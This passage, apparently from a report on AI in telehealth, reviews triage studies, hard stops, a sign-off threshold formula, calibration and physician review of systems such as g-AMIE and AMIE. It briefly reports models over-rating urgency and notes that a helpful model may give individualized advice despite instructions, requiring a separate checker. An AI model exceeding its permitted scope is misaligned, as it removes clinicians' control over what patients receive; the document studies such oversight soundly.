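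Chatbots also mix several kinds of output in one message. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) gives the example of a user who wrote only that she felt dizzy and asked what to do. ChatGPT told her to sit down and sip water, listed reasons to call 911, explained common causes, and only then asked the questions it needed to choose between those causes. If any sentence in such a message needs approval, the company has to require approval for the whole message. Otherwise, a diagnosis included with general information could reach the patient without a physician's review.

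### How often AI underrates emergencies

The best-known recent test is of ChatGPT Health, a consumer service that OpenAI launched in January 2026. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, wrote 60 patient descriptions. Three physicians assigned each an urgency level: monitor at home, see a doctor within weeks, see one within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. The researchers then tested 16 versions of each description, varying the patient's race and sex, barriers to care, and whether family or friends had played down the symptoms, which produced 960 responses.

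In 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (52%), ChatGPT Health underrated the urgency and advised a visit within 24 to 48 hours. It also overrated the urgency of 65% of the cases in which physicians would have advised staying home. In borderline cases, reassurance from family or friends raised the share of changed ratings from 3% to 13%.

The 52% figure comes from two conditions, asthma attacks and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In extra tests with stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta, ChatGPT Health made no such error in 128 responses. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that it recognized classic emergencies but did poorly when the danger depended on how the illness would develop.

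A reviewer in the journal's *Peer Review File* (2026) objected that the prompts didn't resemble real patients' messages and forced the system to choose a single letter. The reviewer also noted that most of the variations hardly changed the answers, so the test was weaker than one would expect from 960 responses.

*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) examined the first objection by giving the original 60 descriptions to six other models. With the original prompt, the models underrated 17% of cases on the four emergency descriptions. When the researchers rewrote the descriptions as patients' messages and let the models answer freely, the figure rose to 50%. It fell to 21% when the models had to answer the same messages with one letter.

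Every free-text answer scored as a miss told the patient to be seen the same day, which the scoring placed in the 24-to-48-hour category. The physician who audited some of the answers also doubted that the asthma patient needed an emergency department. The 52% is therefore a poor estimate of how often chatbots in general miss emergencies, although the reply did not test ChatGPT Health itself.

The reply is less reassuring for a company that wants to issue such advice without review. In 60% of the free-text answers, the advice to seek more urgent care depended on something the model didn't know, such as the patient's blood sugar. Such conditional advice can be a sensible first step in a conversation, but it protects the patient only if she takes the measurement, understands the result and acts on it, or if the software follows up.

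Test results for newer models vary widely by condition and model. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* (Cai, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tested six AI systems three times on each of 50 urological cases in Chinese. Four recognized every emergency, and the other two recognized 98.7% and 93.3%. Even so, 3.1% of all responses contained an error that could cause dangerous delay, harm or unsafe self-treatment.

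Breathing problems were harder for the models to assess. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, ChatGPT-5.5 underestimated the risk in 8% of high-risk cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 16% and Grok 4.1 in 22%. In CARE-Bench, which covers many kinds of complaint, models instructed to be brief, safe and action-oriented still failed to flag between 10% (GPT-5.5) and 57% (HuatuoGPT-o1, a medical model) of urgent cases.

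Many models err towards caution instead. In *Increasing Large Language Model Accuracy for Care-Seeking Advice*, 88% of the errors were overly urgent advice. With the default prompt, the models recognized both emergencies every time but correctly identified only 13% of the cases suited to self-care. Excess caution is safer for the individual patient, but it sends people to emergency departments needlessly and can fill a supervising physician's queue with cases that didn't need review.

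CARE-Bench also measured whether models ask another question when they should, which matters more for the bladder infection visit. Hua and colleagues revealed each patient's story in stages and tested 11 models at 269 points. When the right step was to ask for more information, the models did so 19% of the time without special instructions and 33.5% with them. Their most common mistake was to recommend a non-urgent visit too early. The exact rates are uncertain because the researchers reconstructed the cases from medical dialogues and used another AI model to classify the answers, but the shortfall is large.

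### Closed lists, hard stops and escalation triggers

A *closed list* names the conditions and drugs that the AI may handle, and everything else goes to a clinician. Doctronic's list, for example, has nearly 200 drugs and no antibiotics. Unlike a list of banned drugs, a closed list doesn't require anyone to foresee every danger. It works best when it ties each drug to a condition and a type of patient. Nitrofurantoin is a reasonable choice for a bladder infection but works poorly against kidney infections, so listing the drug alone would be too broad.

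First prescriptions need a narrower list. Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah* reports that Nolla Health's AI may choose only from a set of creams and gels for adults with mild to moderate acne. The pilot excludes patients who are pregnant or have weakened immune systems.

Some patients must be referred to a human clinician even when their condition and drug are on the list. Legion, another company in Utah's program, uses AI to renew psychiatric prescriptions. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Legion's AI must hand the patient to a human clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, pregnancy or severe side effects.

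A safeguard that applies only if the AI detects a crisis can fail because the AI may miss the crisis. ChatGPT Health has a banner that directs people in crisis to a suicide hotline. When Ramaswamy and colleagues described a patient who had thought about taking a lot of pills, the banner appeared in all 16 responses. When they added normal lab results to the same description, it appeared in none. Ten of the 14 descriptions of patients with suicidal thoughts never triggered the banner.

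Confidence scores would not reliably show which outputs need a physician's approval. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots reported high confidence in all 23 of the emergencies they underrated. *ELICITED* (2026), a test of models that gather information before rating urgency, also found that large errors can occur without a drop in confidence.

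A company can make hard stops more reliable by asking every patient a fixed question and having a simple rule, separate from the language model, act on the answer. A missing or unclear answer should trigger the stop, just as a "yes" would. Fixed rules can also miss emergencies. In *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, the British health service's online symptom checker offered a call from a nurse to a patient with acute glaucoma who needed an emergency department, while ChatGPT and Gemini rated the case correctly. The language model should therefore be able to add a stop that the rules missed, but never remove one.

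*Escalation triggers* deal with problems that emerge during a visit:

- **Conflicting information.** Doctronic's software compares a photograph of the patient's prescription label with records from Surescripts, an electronic prescribing network. If the records show a newer prescription with a different dose, the case goes to a clinician licensed in Utah.
- **A finding that needs a physical examination.** A patient can report pain in her side, but a typed conversation cannot establish whether the area over her kidney is tender. The AI should arrange an examination instead of asking more questions.
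- **A request from the patient.** Doctronic's patients may ask for a physician at any point and need not give a medical reason. Pharmacists can also escalate a renewal.

An escalation has to reach someone who can resolve the problem. If Doctronic's software cannot identify the patient or read the prescription, its protocol is to give the patient a technical support email address, which is little help to someone who has run out of heart medication. These cases should also go to a clinician, with a deadline for a reply.

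### The answer that moves the bladder infection case

Doctronic could not treat the 34-year-old woman, because it only renews prescriptions and has no antibiotics on its list. Suppose a service has legal permission to let its AI treat uncomplicated bladder infections with nitrofurantoin in women who are not pregnant. Her complaint and the proposed drug are on the service's closed list. This time the software asks the questions that the original visit left out, and she reports no fever, flank pain, allergies or other medicines.

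Then the AI asks if she could be pregnant, and she answers that her period is a week late. Her case now goes to a physician, because the permission covered only women who are not pregnant and someone has to arrange a pregnancy test and reconsider the treatment. This applies even if the AI's confidence in the diagnosis is unchanged and nitrofurantoin turns out to be suitable. The case also goes to a physician if she skips the question.

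If the woman reported fever and flank pain, her treatment would need approval for a different reason, because she might no longer have the condition on the list. The supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* includes a patient with both symptoms after painful urination, for whom the physicians accepted either a visit within 24 to 48 hours or an immediate trip to the emergency department. The software should tell the woman to be examined that day, without waiting for approval, but withhold the antibiotic until a clinician has decided on the treatment.

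Patients can also give the decisive answer late. One CARE-Bench patient first described frequent urination with back and stomach pain. In her next message, she wrote that a clinic had found blood in her urine but no infection, and that she felt faint whenever she stood up. These details called for urgent care the same day. The software therefore has to check the hard stops and triggers after every message, including any the patient sends after the prescription has gone to the pharmacy.

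## Calculating the point at which sign-off is required

A company's closed list and hard stops don't determine whether every output needs sign-off. Suppose the 34-year-old woman with burning urination is not pregnant, has no fever or flank pain, and lives where the law lets an AI prescribe nitrofurantoin. Whether a physician should still approve the prescription depends on how likely it is to be wrong, how badly a wrong prescription would hurt her, and what a review would achieve and cost. A short calculation combines these factors into a sign-off threshold.

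### The formula

The calculation uses six quantities:

- *p*, the chance that the output contains a harmful error
- *H*, the harm that the error would do if it reached the patient
- *d*, the chance that the reviewing physician catches the error
- *f*, the chance that the physician spoils an output that was correct
- *G*, the harm of a spoiled output
- *c*, the cost of the review, including the physician's time and the patient's wait

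H, G and c must share a unit. Here, one point is the harm of an unnecessary clinic visit.

With probability p the output contains a harmful error, and with probability d the physician catches it, so a review prevents p × d × H points of harm on average. With probability 1 − p the output was fine, and with probability f the physician makes it worse, which adds (1 − p) × f × G points. The review itself costs c. Review before release therefore pays when

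$$p\,d\,H > (1-p)\,f\,G + c$$

Collecting the terms that contain p on the left gives p(dH + fG) > fG + c. Dividing by the bracket gives the threshold:

$$p^* = \frac{fG + c}{dH + fG}$$

An output needs approval if its p is above this value.

This example uses the illustrative values d = 0.65, f = 0.05, G = 5 and c = 0.5. The top of the fraction is 0.05 × 5 + 0.5 = 0.75. If a harmful error is scored at 100 points, perhaps because a kidney infection goes untreated and the patient ends up in hospital, the bottom is 0.65 × 100 + 0.25 = 65.25 and the threshold is about 1.1%. If the error is scored at only 20 points, perhaps for a week on an antibiotic that doesn't work, the bottom is 13.25 and the threshold is about 5.7%. An output with a 3% chance of a harmful error would need approval in the 100-point case but not in the 20-point case.

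The harm from delay can outweigh everything else, as it does with "go now" advice. If the AI wrongly sends a patient to the emergency department, the needless trip might do 10 points of harm. If holding that advice for review does 20 points of harm on average, the formula gives a threshold of 20.25 / 6.75, or 300%. A probability can't exceed 100%, so review before release is never worthwhile in this case.

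Lowering H from 100 to 20 lets a company skip sign-off on outputs that are five times as likely to be harmful. The company shouldn't set H, because it saves most of c when it skips a review, while the patient bears H. Clinicians could set it for each kind of output, or a regulator could where one oversees the service.

### When reviewers catch fewer errors

The value of 0.65 for d is close to a result in Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. In that experiment, 46 dermatology physicians answered questions alone and then saw an AI's answer with its sources. When they had been right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer 64.6% of the time, but only 34.8% if they thought a cited source supported the AI. These percentages come from small samples of 48 and 23 decisions. The physicians had also worked out their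 own answers first, which a hurried reviewer may not do, so 0.65 is probably too high.

With the other values unchanged, the threshold rises as d falls:

| Chance of catching a harmful error (d) | Threshold if H = 100 | Threshold if H = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.8% | 4.1% |
| 0.65 | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| 0.35 | 2.1% | 10.3% |
| 0.10 | 7.3% | 33.3% |

The formula compares the existing review only with no review at all. It leaves out a better review, a visit in which the physician assesses the patient independently, and not offering the service. So although a review that catches one error in ten is poor value, the formula does not show that a company with inattentive reviewers should review less.

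Without review, an output with a 2% chance of a 100-point error causes an average of 2 points of harm per patient. Reviewers who catch 65% of errors prevent 1.3 points, at a total cost of about 0.75. Reviewers who catch 35% prevent only 0.7, slightly less than their cost, so under the formula the company would release the output without review and patients would bear the full 2 points.

Raising d from 0.35 to 0.65 would prevent another 0.6 points per patient, which is more than the 0.5 points a review costs. The company could double its spending on each review to achieve this and still do better than with no review. The company should therefore try to raise a low d before using it as a reason to drop review. Otherwise, a company that rushed its reviewers could use their poor results to justify removing them.

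### Where the estimate of p comes from

Of the six quantities, p is the hardest to obtain, because the software has to estimate it for each patient before anyone knows the outcome. The simplest method is to have the model output a confidence score. Developers can also use the probabilities that a language model assigns to the words it generates, but *OmniMed-Jev* (Tang and Chen, 2026) points out that the probability of a piece of text is not the probability of the diagnosis it expresses. Some newer systems avoid this problem by giving a probability to each answer on a fixed list and choosing among them.

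Confidence can also be estimated from agreement between repeated runs. If the software assesses the same case ten times and proposes a bladder infection nine times, its confidence is 90%. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* cites evidence that this method works better than others in medicine, but the leading models it tested, which are now old, were still overconfident. Repeated runs also use the same patient record, so if nobody asked about pregnancy, all ten will lack that information.

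Comparing different models can expose errors specific to one of them, but models may disagree too often for this to greatly reduce the number of cases physicians must review. Yang and Wu (2026), in *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, gave Qwen, Gemini and GPT models the same 200 sets of patient information and let each model diagnose, ask for more information or defer to a clinician. At least two models chose different actions in 137 cases, so sending every disagreement to a physician would have meant reviewing 68.5% of the cases.

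### Calibration

A confidence score is *calibrated* if it matches how often the system is right. Of 1,000 outputs with 95% confidence, about 950 should be correct. According to Tang and Chen, an overconfident system lets errors through with too little scrutiny, while an underconfident one sends physicians cases it could have handled.

To get p from a confidence score, a company also needs to know what fraction of wrong outputs would be harmful. Suppose it is one in five. An output with a calibrated confidence of 95% then has a 5% chance of being wrong and a 1% chance of being harmful, just below the 1.1% threshold. But if outputs marked 95% are right only 86% of the time, the chance of harm is 2.8%, and the company would mistakenly release them without sign-off.

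Researchers often summarize these mismatches with the *expected calibration error*. They group answers by confidence, usually into ten bands, and measure the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band. They then average the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more answers.

Good calibration is not enough to decide which cases need a physician's sign-off. A system that is right 83% of the time and reports 83% confidence for every patient is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't distinguish between patients. In *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026), rescaling two overconfident models' scores with a single number removed most of the calibration error, but withholding low-confidence answers helped substantially only for the most accurate model.

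### Selective answering and learning to defer

In *selective answering*, a system issues outputs above a confidence cut-off and withholds the rest. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) explains how to choose the cut-off. The developer tests each possible cut-off on a separate set of cases with known answers, calculating *coverage*, the share of cases above it, and *risk*, the share of those that are wrong. The developer then picks a cut-off that keeps the risk below a chosen limit, with a margin for chance. Showing that harmful errors occur in fewer than 1.1% of cases above the cut-off would take roughly 270 such test cases with no harmful errors.

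That limit applies to the average risk across all released outputs, while the sign-off formula applies to each output. A group with an average risk of 1% could contain many outputs with a 0.2% chance of harm and a few with a 5% chance. The developer should therefore check the cases just above the cut-off separately, since the riskier ones are likely to be there.

A confidence cut-off doesn't account for how well the physician would do. *Answer or Defer?* (2026) describes methods that *learn to defer*, which train the AI together with its rule for handing over cases. Suppose the AI has an 80% chance of being right about each of two rashes, while a physician looking at the photographs has a 95% chance with one and a 70% chance with the other. A cut-off would treat both rashes the same way, but a learned rule could send the physician only the one she is more likely than the AI to get right.

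In a conversation, the system must also decide when it has enough information. *DoC* (2026) presents a method that learns when to commit to a diagnosis or wait for more answers, and keeps revising its prediction after committing. This suits telehealth, where a patient can give the decisive answer late in the conversation.

Letting a model ask for more information doesn't necessarily make it safer. Yang and Wu compared a version of Qwen that could only diagnose or abstain with one that could also ask for one more fact. With the extra option, 14 of 32 wrong diagnoses became correct ones or referrals, but the model no longer made 43 of its 105 correct diagnoses. The overall rate of wrong diagnoses barely changed. The 50 patients were synthetic, and no one had established the best action for each case, so the test is better evidence of the model's behavior than of what it should have done.

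*Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) found that giving models an explicit option to abstain led to more safe abstentions, while larger models and more elaborate prompts brought little improvement. A telehealth company can make "refer to a physician" one of the AI's permitted outputs.

### How well current models do

*Jev in Medicine* (Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol with Jev, a system released in September 2026 that assigns probabilities to listed answers and writes no text. The comparison used 1,373 examination questions, about a fifth of which had no correct medical answer among the choices, and 915 difficult published cases. The table shows what would have happened with a 90% confidence cut-off.

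| System and test | Answers above the cut-off | Errors among them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, examination questions | 93.2% | 14.1% |
| GPT-6 Sol, difficult cases | 71.1% | 8.9% |
| Jev, examination questions | 52.9% | 6.6% |
| Jev, difficult cases | 17.3% | 24.1% |

GPT-6 Sol gave at least 90% confidence to 180 of its 237 wrong answers on the examination questions, so a 90% cut-off would have caught only about a quarter of them. Jev was better calibrated on those questions but no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. On the half or so of the questions where each system was most confident, both were right about 94% of the time. Jev's results changed greatly with the task, so a company that set its cut-off using examination questions would be badly misled about difficult cases.

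Models can do much better on easier material. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) tested 13 systems that return probabilities for listed answers. For answers with confidence above 90%, error rates ranged from 1.7% for Jev to 12.8%. Jev was extremely well calibrated in that group, with average confidence of 98.2% and accuracy of 98.3%. Even so, its error rate would exceed the 1.1% threshold if every error were harmful.

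None of these tests involved real patients. Multiple-choice questions supply the relevant facts and a short list of answers, which a telehealth interview does not. The figures are more useful for comparing systems than for setting p in a clinic.

### The Cedars-Sinai and K Health study

Cedars-Sinai Connect, the virtual urgent care clinic described earlier, has used selective answering with real patients. K Health's software interviewed each patient for about five minutes, drew on the patient's health record and prepared recommendations for a physician, who then saw the patient by video. Zeltzer and colleagues studied visits in June and July 2024 by adults with respiratory, urinary, vaginal, eye or dental symptoms. The AI withheld its recommendations in 133 (21%) of the 639 visits with complete records.

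The AI system estimated the probability that the patient needed an emergency department. If that probability fell in an intermediate range, the system suggested that the physician consider a referral and withheld everything else. This rule was narrower than the one described in Tel Aviv University's *Can AI Help Doctors Make Better Diagnoses?*, which says the AI gave suggestions only when its confidence was high. A patient who clearly had no emergency could still receive a recommendation based on an uncertain diagnosis.

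After excluding visits handled by non-physicians, Zeltzer and colleagues had 461 visits with AI recommendations. Experienced physicians reviewed all 199 visits in which the AI and the treating physician differed and a random 85 of the others, and the researchers weighted the results to represent all 461. The reviewers rated the AI's recommendations optimal in 77.1% of visits and the physicians' decisions optimal in 67.1%. For urinary symptoms, they preferred the AI in 40.8% of visits and the physician in 9.2%. Cedars-Sinai's *Artificial Intelligence Has Potential to Aid Physician Decisions During Virtual Urgent Care* (2025) reports that the AI flagged urinary infections that might resist antibiotics and suggested a culture before treatment.

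The study also provides a rough value for p. Reviewers rated 2.8% of the AI's recommendations potentially harmful, with a plausible range of 1.4% to 5.2%. That range lies between the 1.1% and 5.7% thresholds, so review before release would be worthwhile if a typical harmful error meant a loss of 100 points, but not if it meant a loss of 20. The reviewers' examples of potential harm included failing to send a patient with a suspected foreign body in the eye to the emergency department and prescribing without regard to a known allergy. Some of these errors could mean a loss of far more than 20 points.

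Physicians' decisions were potentially harmful more often, at 4.6%, though the two ranges overlap. This suggests that f could be higher than 5%, but it doesn't provide a value for d or f, because physicians had to scroll down to see the AI's advice and may not have done so. If physicians spoiled 20% of correct outputs, the threshold for a 100-point error would double to about 2.3%, still below the 2.8% average.

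K Health paid for the study, its employees took part in the ratings, and the reviewers knew which recommendations came from the AI. The comparison also left out the 133 visits in which the AI withheld its advice. Withholding that advice would be justified if it was worse than the advice the AI gave, but the comparison can't show whether it was.

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) suggests that withholding AI advice itself affects clinicians' accuracy. In the experiment, 259 hospital clinicians treated patients with acute respiratory failure, who could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or a combination. On decisions where the AI was likely to mislead, clinicians were right 62% of the time without AI, 50% when they saw its predictions, and 55% when the AI withheld its predictions and told them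 it was deferring to them.

Clinicians in the deferral group also failed to give 42% of the treatments that patients needed, compared with 31% without AI. They may have taken the lack of a prediction for a condition as a sign that the patient didn't have it. The AI still showed predictions for other conditions, so the effect could differ in a service that withholds nearly everything, as Cedars-Sinai Connect does. A company should measure d separately for cases that the AI defers, because physicians may handle them differently from ordinary cases.

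### Where the threshold fails

A threshold cannot catch errors made with high confidence, and missing information is a common cause of them. Suppose that one in 50 women with the same answers is pregnant, but nobody has asked them about pregnancy. A perfectly calibrated system would give each woman a 2% chance of being pregnant. If the only danger were prescribing to a pregnant patient, and the harm were 20 points, every prescription would fall below the 5.7% threshold and go out without sign-off. Asking about pregnancy would separate the 49 women who could safely have the drug from the one who needed a physician.

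*When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) tested how models respond when they can't determine the answer. On ordinary medical questions, GPT-5 was well calibrated, with 83% accuracy and 81% average confidence. When the correct answer to each question was replaced with "insufficient information", GPT-5 chose that option only 19% of the time, and its average confidence fell to 69%. A cut-off at 80% confidence would have stopped about three-quarters of its wrong answers, so the score was a better warning than the model's choice of answer, though it still missed about a quarter of the errors.

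Models are most likely to overlook missing information when a case looks harmless, such as a complaint of burning urination with no mention of whether the patient is pregnant. Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, on health questions with scoring criteria written by physicians. When a question lacked important context but had no obvious danger signs, the models answered too soon in 73% to 96% of cases. When the question seemed urgent, they did so in 5% to 36%. Across all 861 questions, instructions to be cautious lowered the rate by only 4 to 8 percentage points. Other AI models did the scoring, so the exact rates are uncertain.

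A confidence score also cannot make up for knowledge that the system lacks. *One Score, Two Decisions* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight small models on patients with genetic diseases. The models ranked the right disease first in about 40% of cases of the less rare diseases, but in at most 4.6% of cases of the rarest ones. Larger models did better on the rarest diseases, reaching 22.4%. If a system diagnoses 4.6 of every 100 patients correctly and answers only for the 10 it is most confident about, at most 4.6 of those 10 answers (46%) can be right, however good the confidence score is. A company that measured only overall accuracy would miss this problem, because so few patients have very rare diseases.

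The risk of a rare catastrophe is also difficult to measure. If an error carries a penalty of 10,000 points, perhaps because a patient dies, the formula gives a threshold of about 1 in 8,700. A company would need about 26,000 test cases without such an error to show that its system was below that level. The recent tests used hundreds of cases or a few thousand. In some, the system's confidence and accuracy differed by more than ten percentage points, so an estimate of 1 in 10,000 from such a system would be little better than a guess.

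Averages can also hide harm to particular groups of patients. Suppose the chance of a harmful error is 0.5% for 90% of patients and 6% for the other 10%. The average is 1.05%, below the 1.1% threshold, so a company that looked only at the average would release every output. But the smaller group's risk exceeds even the 5.7% threshold. *Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care* (2026) notes that accurate models can be poorly calibrated, especially for patients unlike those in their training data. A service that expands to a new state, language or age group therefore needs to retest its scores.

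Small studies cannot settle whether such differences exist. The Cedars-Sinai sample included 55 Black patients. At the average rate of 2.8%, one or two of them would have received a potentially harmful recommendation, far too few for a useful comparison. Zeltzer and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was too small to evaluate bias. A company can keep pre-issuance review for a group until it has enough cases from that group to estimate the group's error rate.

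### Why hard stops come first

The software should check for hard stops before it compares p with the threshold. In the formula, a hard stop sets the threshold to zero, so a patient who reports suicidal thoughts goes to a clinician even if the system estimates a 0.01% chance of a harmful error.

Hard stops are necessary even though a very large H already produces a very low threshold, because current systems cannot estimate very small risks accurately. A fixed rule also continues to work when a developer updates the model and its confidence scores change, or when the service starts treating a new group of patients.

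Hard stops also send physicians many patients whom the AI would have treated correctly. If a company adds a stop for every conceivable danger, patients wait longer and physicians have less time for each case. In the formula, c rises and d falls for everyone. Hard stops are best kept for findings that could lead to severe harm and that the software can establish with a direct question.

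## How a remote sign-off works

A hard stop or a low threshold only puts a case in a physician's queue. The most detailed published account of what the physician does next comes from research on g-AMIE, the experimental Google system from the bladder infection visit.

### From the interview to the review screen

g-AMIE needs a separate program to check its replies for individualized advice because worried patients ask what is wrong, and a model trained to be helpful may tell them despite its instructions. The checking program gets up to three attempts to rewrite a reply. Vedadi and colleagues tested the model behind that check on about 1,300 messages that medical students had labeled, and it matched the labels 96% of the time. But the three students agreed with each other on only 80% of the messages, so some of the difficulty lies in the definition of individualized advice. In one borderline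 case, g-AMIE suggested that a patient keep a more detailed log of her blood pressure.

After the interview, the system writes up the patient's history and any measurements. It then drafts the assessment and plan from that text and the transcript, and finally the message to the patient. A mistake in the history can carry through to the assessment, plan and message. In one case, g-AMIE left out the pain in the patient's upper right abdomen, then cited the absence of that pain as evidence against an inflamed gallbladder.

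The software enters "N/A" under any heading for which it has no information, so the physician can see when the allergy section is empty. If a heading contains other text, however, no "N/A" appears for a question that was never asked. The history of the woman with burning urination would describe the burning and frequency, but it wouldn't show that nobody had asked about fever.

Ten outpatient physicians helped design the review screen, each spending 20 minutes sketching an ideal version. All of them wanted the SOAP format and easy access to the transcript, and they wanted to be able to edit the note. On the finished screen, physicians can't edit the transcript, which they use to check the note and the draft message.

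### One sign-off from the study

In one test, an actor played Amy Zhang, a 47-year-old with burning stomach pain, nausea and vomiting. She told g-AMIE that she took omeprazole for heartburn and ibuprofen for headaches. g-AMIE gave her a summary that omitted the ibuprofen and asked if it had missed anything. She then mentioned for the first time that her vomit had looked like coffee grounds, a sign of bleeding in or near the stomach. She asked if it could be cancer, and g-AMIE replied that a doctor would review her case.

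The note listed a peptic ulcer as the most likely diagnosis, followed by gastritis, esophagitis and stomach cancer. It proposed an urgent endoscopy and a drug to reduce stomach acid. The reviewing physician sent the message after adding a warning that the patient should go to a hospital at once if the vomiting returned before her appointment, especially with blood.

The physician didn't add the name or dose of the acid-reducing drug. The message also advised her to avoid spicy and greasy food, large meals and alcohol, but it didn't advise her to avoid ibuprofen, which can cause ulcers and make them bleed. An NP or PA who interviewed the same character wrote in the plan that she should avoid that class of painkillers. The ibuprofen appeared in g-AMIE's transcript, at the end of an answer about heartburn.

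### The experiment

Vedadi and colleagues ran 60 such scenarios. Actors played each patient three times, once with g-AMIE, once with a physician who had recently entered independent practice, and once with an NP or PA. Like g-AMIE, the human interviewers had to withhold advice, write a SOAP note and draft a message. Physicians with a median of 12 years' experience then reviewed all three versions without knowing who had done the interview, and a separate panel of physicians rated the results.

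| Result | g-AMIE | Early-career physicians | NPs and PAs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-listed diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Recommended next steps included in the plan | 38.5% | 32.9% | 34.1% |
| Reviewer sent the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80% | 93.3% |
| Overall quality after review rated favorably | 68.3% | 35.0% | 43.3% |

A Gemini model scored the first two rows against the answers written for each scenario, and g-AMIE runs on Gemini too. The human panel also preferred g-AMIE's diagnoses and plans, so the ranking doesn't depend on the automatic scoring. But even g-AMIE's plans covered well under half of the recommended steps. All three groups often failed to send patients to more urgent care when they needed it.

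The table is poor evidence that g-AMIE would outperform clinicians in an ordinary clinic. Physicians learn to discuss possible diagnoses as they question a patient, but in this study they had to suppress that habit in a typed chat, without training. Vedadi and colleagues warn against reading the results as a measure of how well physicians, NPs or PAs perform in practice. They also note that actors differ from real patients and that the scenarios do not represent the mix of cases in a real clinic. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the study.

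Reviewing a g-AMIE case took a physician about 40% less time than conducting a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. At that rate, a physician could review about 17 cases in the time needed for ten consultations. The saving is useful, but it falls far short of letting each physician review the hundreds of cases a company might hope to assign.

### What the physicians' edits achieved

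The reviewers sent g-AMIE's message in 56 of the 60 scenarios and asked for a follow-up consultation in the other four. The independent panel judged the reviewers' decisions appropriate in only 30 scenarios. In 26, it thought the reviewer should have edited the message differently, and in four, it thought there wasn't enough information to send one.

The reviewers saw a clinically important reason to edit g-AMIE's plan in half of the scenarios, and they were good at removing invented details. But their edits improved the rated quality of g-AMIE's diagnoses in only four scenarios and lowered it in 13. Edits to the human interviewers' notes helped more often, in 12 scenarios for the early-career physicians and 10 for the NPs and PAs. Edits to g-AMIE's plans tended to improve follow-up arrangements but worsen the choice of tests.

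The threshold calculation assumed that a physician spoils 5% of correct outputs. Thirteen out of 60 is 22%, but the two figures aren't directly comparable, because reviewers often shortened the note by deleting g-AMIE's long justification of its diagnoses, and a rater could mark the note down for this even if the patient's treatment stayed the same. g-AMIE's diagnoses also started out better, so they had more room to get worse. Still, a company can't assume that a physician's edits are improvements, and it should have someone else compare a sample of outputs before and after editing.

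In interviews, seven of the reviewers described editing as mentally demanding. They were rewriting the same text for the patient, for other clinicians and for billing, and the screen didn't show whether the patient was in a primary care clinic or an emergency department. They also disliked having only two choices, sending the message or requesting a follow-up consultation. Vedadi and colleagues expect training and a better screen to improve the results, which is plausible, but they tested neither.

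### AMIE in a Boston clinic

In the first clinic study of AMIE, the system from which Google developed g-AMIE, patients instead received individualized medical advice before the clinician who would treat them had seen it. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) describes how 100 patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment. At the end of the chat, AMIE told them its possible diagnoses and presented these as matters to discuss with their clinician.

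Another physician watched every chat live through a shared screen and could stop it if the patient was in danger or distress, if AMIE seemed likely to cause harm, or if the patient asked. Nobody had to stop a chat, but with 100 patients, the true rate of chats that need stopping could still be as high as about 3%. The clinic had also already excluded emergencies, mental health complaints and known pregnancies. The physicians interjected three times, including once to rule out a possible emergency and once to explain when the patient should seek emergency care.

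Two more patients had to leave the study mid-chat, one for a pregnancy-related reason and one for a mental health concern. In both cases, the reason for the visit listed on the chart didn't match what the patient wanted to discuss. A service that checks for hard stops only at booking would have missed both patients.

AMIE's list of up to seven diagnoses included the final one for 88 of the 98 patients who kept their appointments (90%), and the first diagnosis listed was the final one for 55 (56%). Blinded raters found AMIE's plans about as safe and appropriate as the clinicians' but less practical and less cost-effective. The comparison isn't fully independent, because most of the clinicians had AMIE's list before they made their own diagnoses. For 52 patients, no test confirmed the final diagnosis, so AMIE may have influenced the diagnosis that the researchers used to score it. Its accuracy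 was somewhat lower but still high for the 46 patients whose diagnosis a test had confirmed.

The most useful finding for a telehealth company is probably that clinicians reported in 16 of the 60 surveys they returned (27%) that they hadn't had a chance to read the transcript or summary before the visit. Research staff had to email the files because AMIE wasn't connected to the clinic's record system. These patients still saw a clinician, but in a service without a visit, an unread transcript would mean either a delayed answer or an approval without a review. The software should therefore not release an output until the physician has opened the case, although this doesn't ensure that she reads it.

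Watching every chat live uses at least as much physician time as the chat itself. As a compromise, the telehealth platform Alan has tried requiring a general practitioner to rate each reply from its chatbot, Mo, within 15 minutes. The practitioner can also edit a reply or take over the conversation. Vedadi and colleagues object that such a service can grow only as fast as its supply of available clinicians, so they separated the patient interview from the physician's review.

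### Penda Health: the AI checks the clinician

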